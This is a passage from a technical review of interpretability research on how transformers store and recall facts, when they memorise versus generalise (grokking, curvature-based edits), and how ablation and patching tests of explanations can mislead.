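Another way to explain a fact is to trace it to the training data. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example had been given more or less weight. Google DeepMind thinks this could be informative for a language model, because the model picked up its facts while learning to predict text in general. For example, it might show whether "baseball" after a little-known player's name comes from an article about that player or from many articles about people with similar names. The method would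 be pointless for a small network trained on a random table, since each answer obviously comes from its own entry.

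## How many facts a network can store

Google DeepMind's team started from a trained model and tried to work out how it looks up facts. Researchers can also study fact storage by choosing some facts and constructing weights that store them. They then know how the network works and can compare its size with that of a trained one.

### Three facts in a matrix

The simplest store is the matrix of key–value products described earlier, called an associative memory. Suppose the keys have only two entries, with (1, 0) for the Colosseum, (0, 1) for the Louvre and (0.6, 0.8) for Big Ben. If each country has its own row, the matrix is simply a list of the keys:

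| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the matrix by the Colosseum's key gives 1 for Italy, 0 for France and 0.6 for the United Kingdom. Italy scores highest, but the United Kingdom's 0.6 is interference, caused by the overlap between the Colosseum's key and Big Ben's. Multiplying the matrix by Big Ben's key gives 0.6 for Italy, 0.8 for France and 1 for the United Kingdom, so the correct answer leads by only 0.2.

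Adding a fourth fact makes this memory return a wrong answer. Storing the Eiffel Tower's location with the key (0.8, 0.6) changes the row for France to (0.8, 1.6). Big Ben's key now gives 1.76 for France and still 1 for the United Kingdom, so the memory returns France for Big Ben, even though the row for the United Kingdom hasn't changed.

Longer vectors reduce the problem, because two random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With d entries, a typical overlap is about 1/√d. If the values are random too, each of the other facts adds an error of about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. The errors have random signs, so for N facts they add up to about √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1. With 1,000 entries and 10,000 facts, the typical error is 0.1. If the keys had to be exactly at right angles, there would be room for only 1,000 facts.

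Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove this estimate in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. A d-by-d matrix can store close to d² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its capacity grows in proportion to its number of weights. The proof assumes random embeddings and a different answer for every key. The second assumption matters because when facts share an answer, as in the Eiffel Tower example, their overlaps add up in one row.

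### The smallest possible store

Counting gives a limit that no design can beat. If F facts have A possible answers each, there are A^F possible tables. A memory of B bits has 2^B states and needs a different one for each table, so

B ≥ F log₂ A.

For 1,500 athletes and three sports, this is 1,500 × 1.585, or about 2,400 bits, the size of a short paragraph of text. The figure is lower if some sports are more common than others. It covers only the sports, so recognising the names takes more storage. The five layers in the athlete study have roughly 260 million weights, which is ample room for these facts, though the layers also have to store whatever else the model uses them for.

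The limit applies to bits, so counting parameters can be misleading. Nichani and colleagues point out that some published designs store N facts in only about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits of precision.

### Measured capacities

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information trained transformers store. They invented people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry 47.6 bits per person. They wrote these facts out in varied English sentences and used them to train GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. They then used each model's loss on the names and attributes alone to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided this by its number of parameters.

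After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1. Models without MLP layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model predicts the tokens better than chance, it can be used to encode the sequence in fewer bits, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers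 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

Morris and colleagues' figure is closer to raw storage, because it counts everything a model retains about random sequences, which contain nothing to learn beyond the data itself. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which the model has to extract from sentences with varied wording and connect to a name, so their figure is closer to usable knowledge. Morris and colleagues attribute this lower figure to quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li found it in 16-bit models and tested quantization separately. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

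Neither number holds for every model and dataset. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and small transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The training data also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much useless text, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss from about twentyfold to twofold.

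This makes it risky to infer a model's size from what it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the parameter counts of closed models from their factual knowledge, and it cites the two results as a theoretical link between knowledge and size, at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model trained on ordinary web text could fall well below that range for any particular set of facts.

The measurements rule out storing each person in a separate neuron, at least in a network filled to capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about an invented person take up about 25 parameters. A single MLP neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model has 1,536 weights, about 60 times as many. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, do use separate neurons, with three for every pair of subject and answer. They chose this readable design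 to keep their mathematics simple and note that overlapping embeddings would need fewer parameters.

### Building a store into an MLP

An MLP can reduce interference by raising each overlap between the current key and a stored key to a power, which a single matrix can't do. Nichani and colleagues do this with random weights in the first layer and weights given by a formula in the second. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared and 0.001 when cubed, while an exact match stays at 1. With tenth powers, Big Ben's key in the example would give France 0.8¹⁰ + 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.77 and the United Kingdom 1, so the network would choose the correct country.

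Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can pick out a subject and a relation from irrelevant words and recall the answer. The facts can be stored in either the attention weights or the MLP, as long as the one that stores them is large enough. The proof assumes that different relations, such as president and capital, never share an answer.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give each answer a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. The code can be this short because a random projection to fewer dimensions roughly preserves which answer scores highest. The MLP's neurons turn a key into the code for its answer, and a final matrix expands the code into a full output vector. To find the weights, the researchers choose one of the two input matrices at random. The outputs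 then depend linearly on the other matrix, so they can find it by solving a system of linear equations, which has a solution if there are at least as many unknowns as equations.

An even simpler recipe comes from Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, the full paper behind the Hazy Research post mentioned earlier. (A Hebbian memory is another name for an associative memory.) The whole network is

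MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), with
B = the sum over all facts of v_i (Ak_i ⊙ Gk_i)ᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The matrices A and G are random, and B is an associative memory that uses the transformed keys. No training is involved. The output is approximately the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the square of its key's overlap with x.

Garcia and colleagues analyse the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the score of a competing answer. For m neurons and vectors with d entries, the smallest margin is at least

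1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. The margin stays positive if md, and with it the number of parameters, grows in proportion to F log F. This matches the growth of the information limit if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, but with limited precision the construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in bits.

Inside a transformer, the margin needs to be clearly above zero, because attention mixes some of the surrounding words into the key. When the researchers inserted trained MLPs into a transformer, recall lagged behind until the margin reached that level. The closer an MLP is to its capacity, the less noise it tolerates. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Rescaling the answer vectors to spread them out more evenly let an MLP store more facts, but also made its output more sensitive to small changes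 in the input, and so harder for the transformer to use.

Editing the facts is easy because the builder knows where they are. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that stored who wrote which book, then swapped in a new MLP with 10% of the facts changed. On a score that combines successful edits, unchanged facts and reworded prompts, swapping the MLP reached 0.999, while the best existing editing method reached 0.550. The comparison favours swapping, because the other methods were designed for models whose facts were not deliberately put in a known place.

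### Facts in the embeddings

All these MLP designs take the embeddings as given. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the facts in the embeddings. In its construction, each subject's vector consists of blocks, one for each relation. The Colosseum's vector would have one block for Italy, one for Rome and one for the first century. The same small MLP works for every subject, because it only has to select a block. If the question is about the country, the MLP can push the other blocks below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

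With N subjects and R relations, vectors with 6R log N + 1 entries are enough, and the MLP's width also grows only with R log N. But the information limit still applies. The embedding table has a row for every subject, so the total number of parameters is about the same as in other designs.

The proofs rest on different assumptions:

| Construction | Proven size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
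| Nichani and colleagues (MLP) | About F log¹² F parameters | Random embeddings, spread evenly in all directions |
| Dugan and colleagues | About F log A parameters, more if the answer vectors are hard to separate | Keys in no special arrangement; every answer can be made to score highest |
| Garcia and colleagues | About F log F parameters, more if the embeddings cluster | Vectors long enough compared with log F |
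| Ravfogel and colleagues | Vectors with 6R log N + 1 entries and a small MLP | Freely chosen embeddings; one token per subject; no two subjects share an answer to the same question |

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that trained networks also use their embeddings heavily. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a random set of facts perfectly. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which they present as much better scaling than earlier studies found. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the attention and MLP weights had 4,617 parameters in total, or about one for every eleven facts.

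However, each entity had its own row in the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters at that size. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The logarithmic law therefore describes the width of the vectors, not the number of parameters needed to store a fact.

Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. Vectors of 6 entries were enough for 9,216 entities and one relation, but 96 entities and 96 relations required 45 entries. In the latter case, the table has only 192 rows and holds about a quarter of the network's parameters, yet the network still stores roughly 1.8 bits per parameter. So training can put facts in the table or in the layers, depending on where there is room.

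### Do trained models store facts this way?

A construction proves that a network could store facts in a certain way, but showing that trained networks do so requires other evidence. Nichani and colleagues found that the number of facts small trained transformers can store grows in proportion to their number of parameters. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports the same growth for one-layer transformers when the sequences are short. Both results fit the associative memory, but they also fit any efficient alternative, so capacity is weak evidence of how trained networks store facts.

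The remaining gap in size suggests that training finds something better than the formulas. The constructed MLPs of Dugan and colleagues needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones. The best version by Garcia and colleagues, which fits the matrices to the facts instead of drawing them at random, still needed 6 to 10 times as many. But Dugan and colleagues also found that one measure of how easily the answer vectors can be separated predicts the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs, with an R² above 0.97, so the same difficulty affects both kinds of network, even if their solutions may differ.

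Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of the usual form can be rewritten exactly, after a rescaling, as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, provided the stored examples are varied enough. This holds both for an MLP that adds numbers and for one that stores facts. Like the fact that any finite function can be written as a table, the result can't be used to determine whether a network is adding numbers or storing facts.

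The geometric account has the best evidence from interventions, though only in small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. A separate linear map for each relation could recover the answer from a subject's embedding almost perfectly. The researchers then froze the network, invented a new set of facts and calculated new subject embeddings to match. Without retraining, the MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, which an MLP that had stored the old facts could not have done.

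The networks' mistakes support the same conclusion. When the vectors were too short for all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In networks with fixed random embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

The evidence for pretrained models is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. They trained linear probes on five language models to predict the output direction of the right answer from the vector at the end of a subject's name. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, probes on the best layer of each of three models ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Probes on the initial embeddings did worse than probes on later layers.

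That difference limits what the geometric account can explain in a large model. A network with one token per landmark can store "Italy" in the embedding of the Colosseum, but Llama's embedding of "um" can't contain it, so earlier layers have to add it. The selector describes how a model might read a finished subject vector, but Google DeepMind could not explain the lookup that fills the vector. Garcia and colleagues don't explain it either, since they analyze constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer, not the MLPs of pretrained models.

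## Telling a memorised answer from a general rule

A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 could have memorised the sum, calculated it or guessed. Testing the model on new examples doesn't fully settle which, because guesses and superficial cues also produce some right answers, and a network can contain a rule before its answers reflect it. The clearest evidence comes from small networks, because researchers can follow their training from start to finish.

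### What happens before the jump

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition first memorised its training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this late jump grokking.

To see what led up to it, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures and computed them throughout training. They based both on what they knew about the finished network, which adds by rotation at five key frequencies.

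- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low only if the rotation algorithm gives the right answers by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Stored answers have no reason to follow particular waves, so they should mostly survive this. Excluded loss is low if the network can still answer from memory.

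| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network moves from stored answers to rotation, but the losses on training and test pairs barely change, so looking only at its answers would not reveal the shift. The general mechanism is in place before test accuracy jumps.

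The delay makes sense if both mechanisms add to the same logits. Suppose that on an unseen pair the rotation raises the right answer's logit by 3, while what remains of memorisation raises a wrong answer's logit by 5. The network gets the pair wrong until the contribution from memorisation shrinks below 3. Restricted loss falls earlier because it excludes that contribution.

Both measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have computed them before working out the algorithm. They also don't predict when the jump will come. In five runs with different starting weights, memorisation always ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases varied in length.

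### Why weight decay favours the rule

Nanda and colleagues found that weight decay drives the change. Without it or a penalty with a similar effect, their networks never generalised. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the rotation algorithm never formed.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason. Training with weight decay minimises

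prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the decay. Larger logits make right answers more confident and reduce the first term, but they usually need larger weights, which increase the second. Training therefore favours whichever circuit gets larger logits from the same weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one. If the efficient circuit is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

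A general rule doesn't have to change when the training set grows, while a memorising circuit has to store each new example. If, to use made-up numbers, the rule needs 100 units of squared weight and memorising needs 0.05 units per example, memorising needs less weight below 2,000 examples and the rule needs less above that. Varma and colleagues used this crossover, the critical dataset size, to predict two new effects, and then observed both. A network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued its training on a much smaller dataset. When they trained another network on a dataset near the critical size, its test accuracy improved late and reached only 83%.

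They also reproduced grokking in a simulation where both circuits were lookup tables, one with the right answers for all inputs and the other with answers for only the training examples. When the complete table needed smaller weights to produce the same output but was slower to learn, the simulated test loss fell late, as in a real network. A late drop in test loss is therefore not evidence that a network has found a rule. For modular addition, the evidence comes from finding waves in the weights and observing the effect of deleting them.

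Some observations fit the efficiency account less well. The account implies that the critical size should not depend on the strength of the weight decay. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 53, with about 840 training pairs, the networks never generalised at the original strength and did at five times that strength. This fits the account only if the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised with longer training.

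*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing, so grokking doesn't require weight decay or shrinking weights. The efficiency account can still explain why weight decay produces grokking, since Varma and colleagues argued that their conditions are sufficient. But something else must favour the general rule in networks that grok without weight decay while their weights grow.

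### How a few frequencies win

Efficiency explains why training prefers a rule, but not why the rule consists of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which also described the networks' majority vote, follows single neurons from their random starting weights. At first, each neuron's weights contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, the angle by which the output phase differs from twice the input phase. For modulus p, early in training,

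growth rate of α ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D
growth rate of β ≈ p · α² · cos D.

A wave that starts twice as large in both places grows four times as fast. One that is 60 degrees out of alignment grows half as fast as an aligned one, and one that is more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first. Alignment also improves faster as the waves grow, so a small early lead becomes a large one. He et al. proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment eventually dominates the neuron. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

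The proof assumes neurons that square their input, small starting weights and training on every possible pair. Since this leaves no unseen pairs, the proof explains how waves form but not why generalisation comes late. To explain the delay, He and colleagues rely on experiments with ReLU networks trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker ones, and test loss fell sharply while the weights were still growing. After about step 10,000, the weights shrank and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

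These networks got about 70% of the test pairs right while they were still only memorising. Their design treats a + b and b + a identically, and about 70% of the test pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order. They failed completely on the other test pairs. A network can therefore answer some test examples from memory even if those exact examples were not in its training set.

He and colleagues describe the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from statistics of the training data. If the first number is 3, the answer is the second number shifted by 3, and each first number gives a different shift. Shifting a wave around the circle doesn't change its frequency, so early in training each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

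The same equations show how weight decay filters neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron's wave has the same size s in all three sets of weights (for a, for b and for the answer) and its phases are aligned. Then

growth rate of s = C · s² − λ · s,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a constant that depends on the data and the activation function. The wave grows if s is above λ/C and fades if it is below.

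This approach also predicted what networks would learn on a different task, XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR, the data statistics imply patterns of +1 and −1, called the Hadamard basis, instead of waves. Networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 developed these patterns. This result is better evidence than another fit to modular addition, where researchers already knew what to look for. But the derivation holds only while the weights are small, so the explanation of the cleanup phase still rests on experiments.

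### Rules hidden under wrong answers

Researchers can force a network to memorise by training it on random wrong answers, which no rule predicts. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. After training, keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights brought accuracy on unseen pairs close to 100%, even with 80% wrong answers. The discarded part of the weights still fitted many of the wrong answers but was little use on unseen pairs.

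The network had therefore learned to add, although its outputs didn't show it. The filter only removes things, so it does not seem to have put the rule there, even though Liu and Lu chose it knowing that addition uses waves. Addition also requires the phases of the three sets of weights to match, and in the filtered neurons they did.

Sorting whole neurons into ones that add and ones that memorise is harder. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) identified memorising neurons in similar networks, and removing them made the networks reproduce fewer of the wrong answers and more of the right ones. But when Liu and Lu split their networks by neuron, accuracy improved less than with the frequency filter, which suggests that many neurons both add and memorise.

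Recalling a memorised answer can depend on applying the general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models trained on some wrong answers still compute the right result on those examples, then reuse the intermediate steps to produce the wrong answer they memorised. When the memorisation fails, the models give the right answer. These memorised wrong answers therefore can't be cleanly classified as either stored or derived.

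The order of learning doesn't show whether a network has memorised its answers or learned a general rule, either. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised first, while the models in *Reason to Rote* generalised first. Liu and Lu found that networks fit random wrong answers faster than right ones at the very start of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* traces this to coincidences in the data. Two different pairs with the same first number never have the same correct sum, but their random answers sometimes match, and then one change to the weights for that number helps with both pairs.

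### Separating weights by curvature

Nobody can list the key frequencies of a language model's knowledge, so *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general signal, the curvature of the loss. Curvature in a given direction is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly that way. Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, since a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting an example exactly.

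The pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for 9,999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so directions that serve only one text look flat compared with directions that many texts share.

Merullo and colleagues estimated this average from about 20 million tokens of text. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

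W = sum of C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ,

where v_j is a pattern in the layer's input, u_i is a pattern in its output, and C_ij is the size of the piece. The estimated curvature of a piece is λ_i × μ_j. Here μ_j measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across the text, and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. In three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

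Before the edit, the model continued 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it did so for 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that is trained on examples of what to forget got the quotations down only to 60%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
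| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

Comparing the two kinds of factual question helps isolate recall, because the model has to read and answer both but only has to recall the fact for one. Accuracy also fell more for rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for the CEOs of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries.

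Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation. Merullo and colleagues also deleted the smallest components of the matrices using a standard decomposition that ignores the loss, which reduced recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations. But curvature separated memorised from ordinary text more consistently, and how far a task's performance fell roughly matched which pieces it relied on.

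### What the loss of arithmetic implies

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, down to "20 + 80 + 160", but then gave 220 instead of 260. This error might suggest that the model had memorised its sums, but it doesn't show that it had.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have stored the sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little else uses. Their measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it averages curvature over general text. If only one token in a thousand involves arithmetic, a mechanism that handles every sum will have low average curvature, just as a stored passage does. The helix for numbers in GPT-J and the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B could both have low average curvature for this reason. The result shows that arithmetic relies on specialised weights, but these could implement a rule, a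 collection of partial rules or a table of stored sums.

Measuring curvature on arithmetic problems alone might distinguish between the possibilities. Weights used for all sums should then have high curvature, while weights that store individual sums should still have low curvature.

The good scores for logical reasoning also need careful interpretation. Merullo and colleagues give an example where the edit corrected the model's answer for "False or not (True) and False" to False. But the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True along the way. This mistake didn't affect the final answer, because anything joined to False by "and" is False. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as successful reasoning.

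### Recall, cues and guesses

A model can also complete a fact correctly without having memorised it. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may answer "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from a dataset widely used to study factual recall. The model could have relied on such a cue for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the fact.

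They therefore built new sets of prompts for three models and sorted the predictions with a few tests. They counted a prediction as a guess if it was among the model's top three for fewer than five rewordings of a question. To isolate surface cues, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have stored anything, and kept the confident predictions that matched a known bias. For exact recall, they required a confident and correct prediction about a well-known subject, with no cue detected. They used ordinary sentences that don't state a fact as a comparison.

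Saynova and colleagues then repeated two earlier experiments on each set. One was causal tracing, which restores single activations after adding noise to the subject. The other blocked the last position from attending to chosen words. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| | Exact recall | Surface cues | Guesses | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where restoring activations helps most | Middle MLP layers, end of the subject | No single place | Late layers, last position | Late layers, last position |
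| Fall in probability when the subject is blocked | 80% | Little or none | 40% | 7% |
| Fall when other words are blocked | 15% to 45% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Meng and colleagues had taken a peak in the middle MLP layers to mark the site of recall. Only exact recall clearly showed this peak, which supports their interpretation. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts answered by recall, cues and guesses, the average showed the same peak, even though two thirds of the prompts lacked it individually. An average over correct answers can therefore reflect a mechanism that did not produce most of them.

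The sorting is imperfect. The filters miss some cues, such as those in the names of companies or places, and the results changed with how probable the predictions were. The surface-cue set also mixes cases where the model relies on the sound of a name with cases where it ignores the name and relies on the wording of the question. This may be why blocking the subject had so little effect there. The recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 different facts.

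A small classifier given only the tracing results could nevertheless distinguish the four kinds of prediction with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance. For real people, a stored fact and a cue can also point to the same answer. A Swedish-sounding name makes "Sweden" more likely even if the model has stored Lindgren's birthplace, so sorting prompts into separate sets can't show how much the fact and the name each contributed.

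## How explanations are tested, and how the tests mislead

Most of the evidence about how transformers add numbers and recall facts comes from removing parts of a model or copying activations between runs. These experiments usually change one part at a time, while an explanation describes the way many parts work together. Researchers have developed stricter tests for whole explanations, but these can mislead too.

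### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

An ablation must replace the activation it removes with something else. Zeros are a poor choice if the component never normally outputs zero, because later layers receive inputs that never occurred in training. An average is closer to normal, but it removes variation that later layers may rely on. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefer to use the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. This keeps the component's activity typical and breaks only its connection to the current input.

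*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) applies this idea to a complete explanation. In its example, a network receives three numbers and has to detect whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose a researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C plays no part. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

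Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements at once, choosing the other inputs at random. If the explanation is right, performance should not change. A more specific explanation allows more replacements, so the test is harder to pass.

The team tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. They had an account of which three attention heads decide the answer and where those heads get their information. Two partial versions of the account preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, but the full version preserved only 72%. They also tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The simple version preserved 35%, and several additions, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised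 this to 86%.

Passing a causal scrubbing test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that the results helped convince the team to give up interpretability research, and that he knew of no very faithful explanation of any model except toy models. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a similar test.

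### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal scrubbing mostly checks which changes leave the answer unchanged. A complementary test changes an intermediate value and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory, in which an explanation pairs each variable of a simple algorithm with a part of the network. The explanation is faithful if changing a variable and changing its matching part always have corresponding effects.

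Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c, storing a + b in a particular activation. The researcher can test this in three steps.

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 6 and 9, and save the activation that is supposed to hold a + b, which is now 10.
3. Copy that activation into the first run. The algorithm now has 10 + 3, so the network should answer 13.

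Other answers would point to other explanations:

| What the copied activation holds | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| Only a | 9 |
| Only b | 10 |
| a + b | 13 |
| b + c | 16 |
| The final total | 19 |

All these networks would give the same answers on ordinary problems. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

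The researcher has to choose the algorithm and guess where the network stores each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong guesses can miss real structure. A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by training a direction in the activations until swaps along it have the desired effect. This makes the test much more flexible, and that flexibility creates new ways for the test to go wrong.

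### Other layers compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since the replacement also removes information that later layers use.

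The reason is that later layers compensated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 added more to the answer than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 5 to the logit would lower it by only about 1.5.

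Earlier researchers had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model showed it too, and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward backups.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Measuring the component's direct effect doesn't fully solve this, because later MLP layers routinely cancel some of what earlier layers add. Compensation may also explain some of the second, deeper paths that Hochman and colleagues found for recalling the same fact.

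### Directions that only work when patched

Patching can make the opposite mistake and make an unused component look important. Makelov and colleagues, who explained why fact edits can succeed in the wrong layers, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x.

The network's output comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 could affect it but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the sum of units 1 and 2 from a run on x = 5. The sum changes from 1 to 5 while the difference between the two units stays at 1, so the three units now hold 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5, even though unit 3 still holds 1.

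The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The right last word is "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which patching reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that patching reversed the model's preference on average.

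| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect depends on a disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The directions they found for facts also lost their effect without the disconnected part.

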